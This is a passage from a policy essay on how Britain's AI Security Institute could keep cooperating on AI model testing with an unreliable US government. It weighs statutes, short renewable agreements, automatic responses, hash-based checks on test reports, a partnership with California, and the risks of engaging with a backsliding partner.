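If the bill became law, a president could no longer end the partnership alone. Trump could veto it, so its supporters might attach it to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes another useful provision, which would let the government block a dangerous model but protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

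A statute does little good if the executive ignores it and Congress does nothing. Britain would probably struggle to enforce the statute in an American court.

Britain could also pass a law requiring companies to submit frontier models to AISI for testing before selling them in Britain, although a company could respond by keeping its model off the British market. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Until then, AISI can test models only if companies agree.

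### Short terms and automatic responses

Short, renewable terms limit how much a state can lose before it discovers that its partner is unreliable. In the earlier example, Britain gained 3 if the United States complied and lost 6 if not, so it should have stayed out when the chance of compliance was 60%. Now suppose that the two sides exchange a quarter of the material every three months, and that an unreliable partner cheats in the first quarter. If Britain notices and refuses to renew, it loses only 1.5, and the expected value becomes

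0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2

Britain should now sign, but a shrewder partner might behave well until the exchange included something especially valuable, so each stage should be worth about the same. Frequent renewals also give both governments more chances to demand something unrelated, such as a change to food rules. And AISI could not plan several years ahead around work that the Americans might stop in three months.

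Ministers may not dare to punish a powerful ally, so an agreement could make some responses automatic. For example, it could state that if AISI receives a model less than ten days before release, AISI will stop sending its newest testing methods the next day and resume when access returns. The trigger should be something both sides can observe, such as a date, rather than a judgement about good faith.

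The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked somewhat like this. A participant that accused Iran of a serious breach could bring back UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but Iran did not return to compliance. An automatic response can punish a breach without restoring cooperation, and the United States could respond to one with tariffs on British cars.

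### Checks that do not depend on the partner's institutions

Some checks do not depend on the partner's press or courts. AISI can buy ordinary access to a released American model and repeat CAISI's tests. Satellites can spot large data centres, and detecting breaches sooner makes it safer to sign an agreement with a partner that may not keep it.

The two institutes could also make it harder for a politician to alter a finished report unnoticed. When CAISI's testers complete a report, they could run it through a standard program that turns any file into a short code, called a hash, and send the hash to AISI straight away. AISI could not read the report from the hash, but changing even one word of the report would produce a different hash. When CAISI later handed over the report, AISI could recalculate the hash and check whether it matched the original.

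This would expose an edit made after the testers had finished, but not an order to leave something out of the first draft. It also would not help if CAISI handed over nothing. Outside testers cannot examine models that companies use only internally unless someone gives them access.

Ryan notes that negotiators spent a decade on checks for the treaty banning biological weapons, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. He concludes that governments should start designing checks for AI before they need them.

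### California as a partner

Most of the leading American AI companies are based in California, which has its own legislature and courts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. It was the first of several such state laws, and Amodei mentions later ones in New York and Illinois. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employee whistleblowers. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

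AISI can read what companies publish under SB 53 without anyone's permission, but the incident reports are confidential. The law lets California share them with other state bodies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments.

The US Constitution bars states from making treaties and restricts their other agreements with foreign powers, but states often sign non-binding agreements. California linked its carbon market to Quebec's in 2014. The first Trump administration sued to end the link in 2019, and a federal judge ruled for California in 2020. An agreement to compare methods for analysing AI incidents would commit the state to less than a shared carbon market does.

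The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. Semafor's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC* reports that a proposed moratorium on them did not pass in 2025. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them and courts can strike them down. Foreign governments should therefore use California's rules without depending on them.

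Cooperation with California would not protect Britain from federal export controls. The state could not have restored Britain's access to Fable 5 in June. If Britain worked closely with a Democratic state while its relations with a Republican president were poor, it might also appear to be taking sides in American politics.

### Does engagement reward backsliding?

The case for working with a backsliding government is strongest where both countries face the same danger. If AISI and CAISI find a flaw in a model's safeguards and the company fixes it, users in both countries are safer, regardless of what is happening to Congress. Teams that stop working together may take years to rebuild trust. Staying in contact also makes it easier to resume closer cooperation after an election. Hungary's new government could act quickly in 2026 partly because the country had never left the EU.

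The argument against engagement is that it can help keep a backsliding government in power. The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen argued in 2020 that EU money had helped sustain Viktor Orbán's rule in Hungary. The EU later froze billions of euros, and Péter Magyar campaigned partly on a promise to recover them. His victory had several causes, but it suggests that a partner can attach conditions to its help without driving the country away. However, the freeze also encouraged Orbán's vetoes.

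Democracy Without Borders' *How the rise of autocracies is reshaping global governance* warns that democracies leave authoritarian governments to set the agenda if they walk away from informal groups such as the G20, but may make illiberal norms look respectable if they take part uncritically. It recommends pressing these groups to be more open and to include civil society. For AI testing, this could mean insisting that both institutes publish at least a summary of every joint test.

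Some kinds of cooperation help a backsliding leader more than others. A joint test for biological dangers gives the leader almost nothing of political use, so partners have little reason to stop it. A state visit to announce billions in investment gives the leader prestige, and an AI tool for the police gives the leader power, so partners have more reason to withhold these or attach conditions. Methods for finding software flaws can be used to protect people or to repress them, so AISI could tell the Americans about each flaw it finds without sharing the method.
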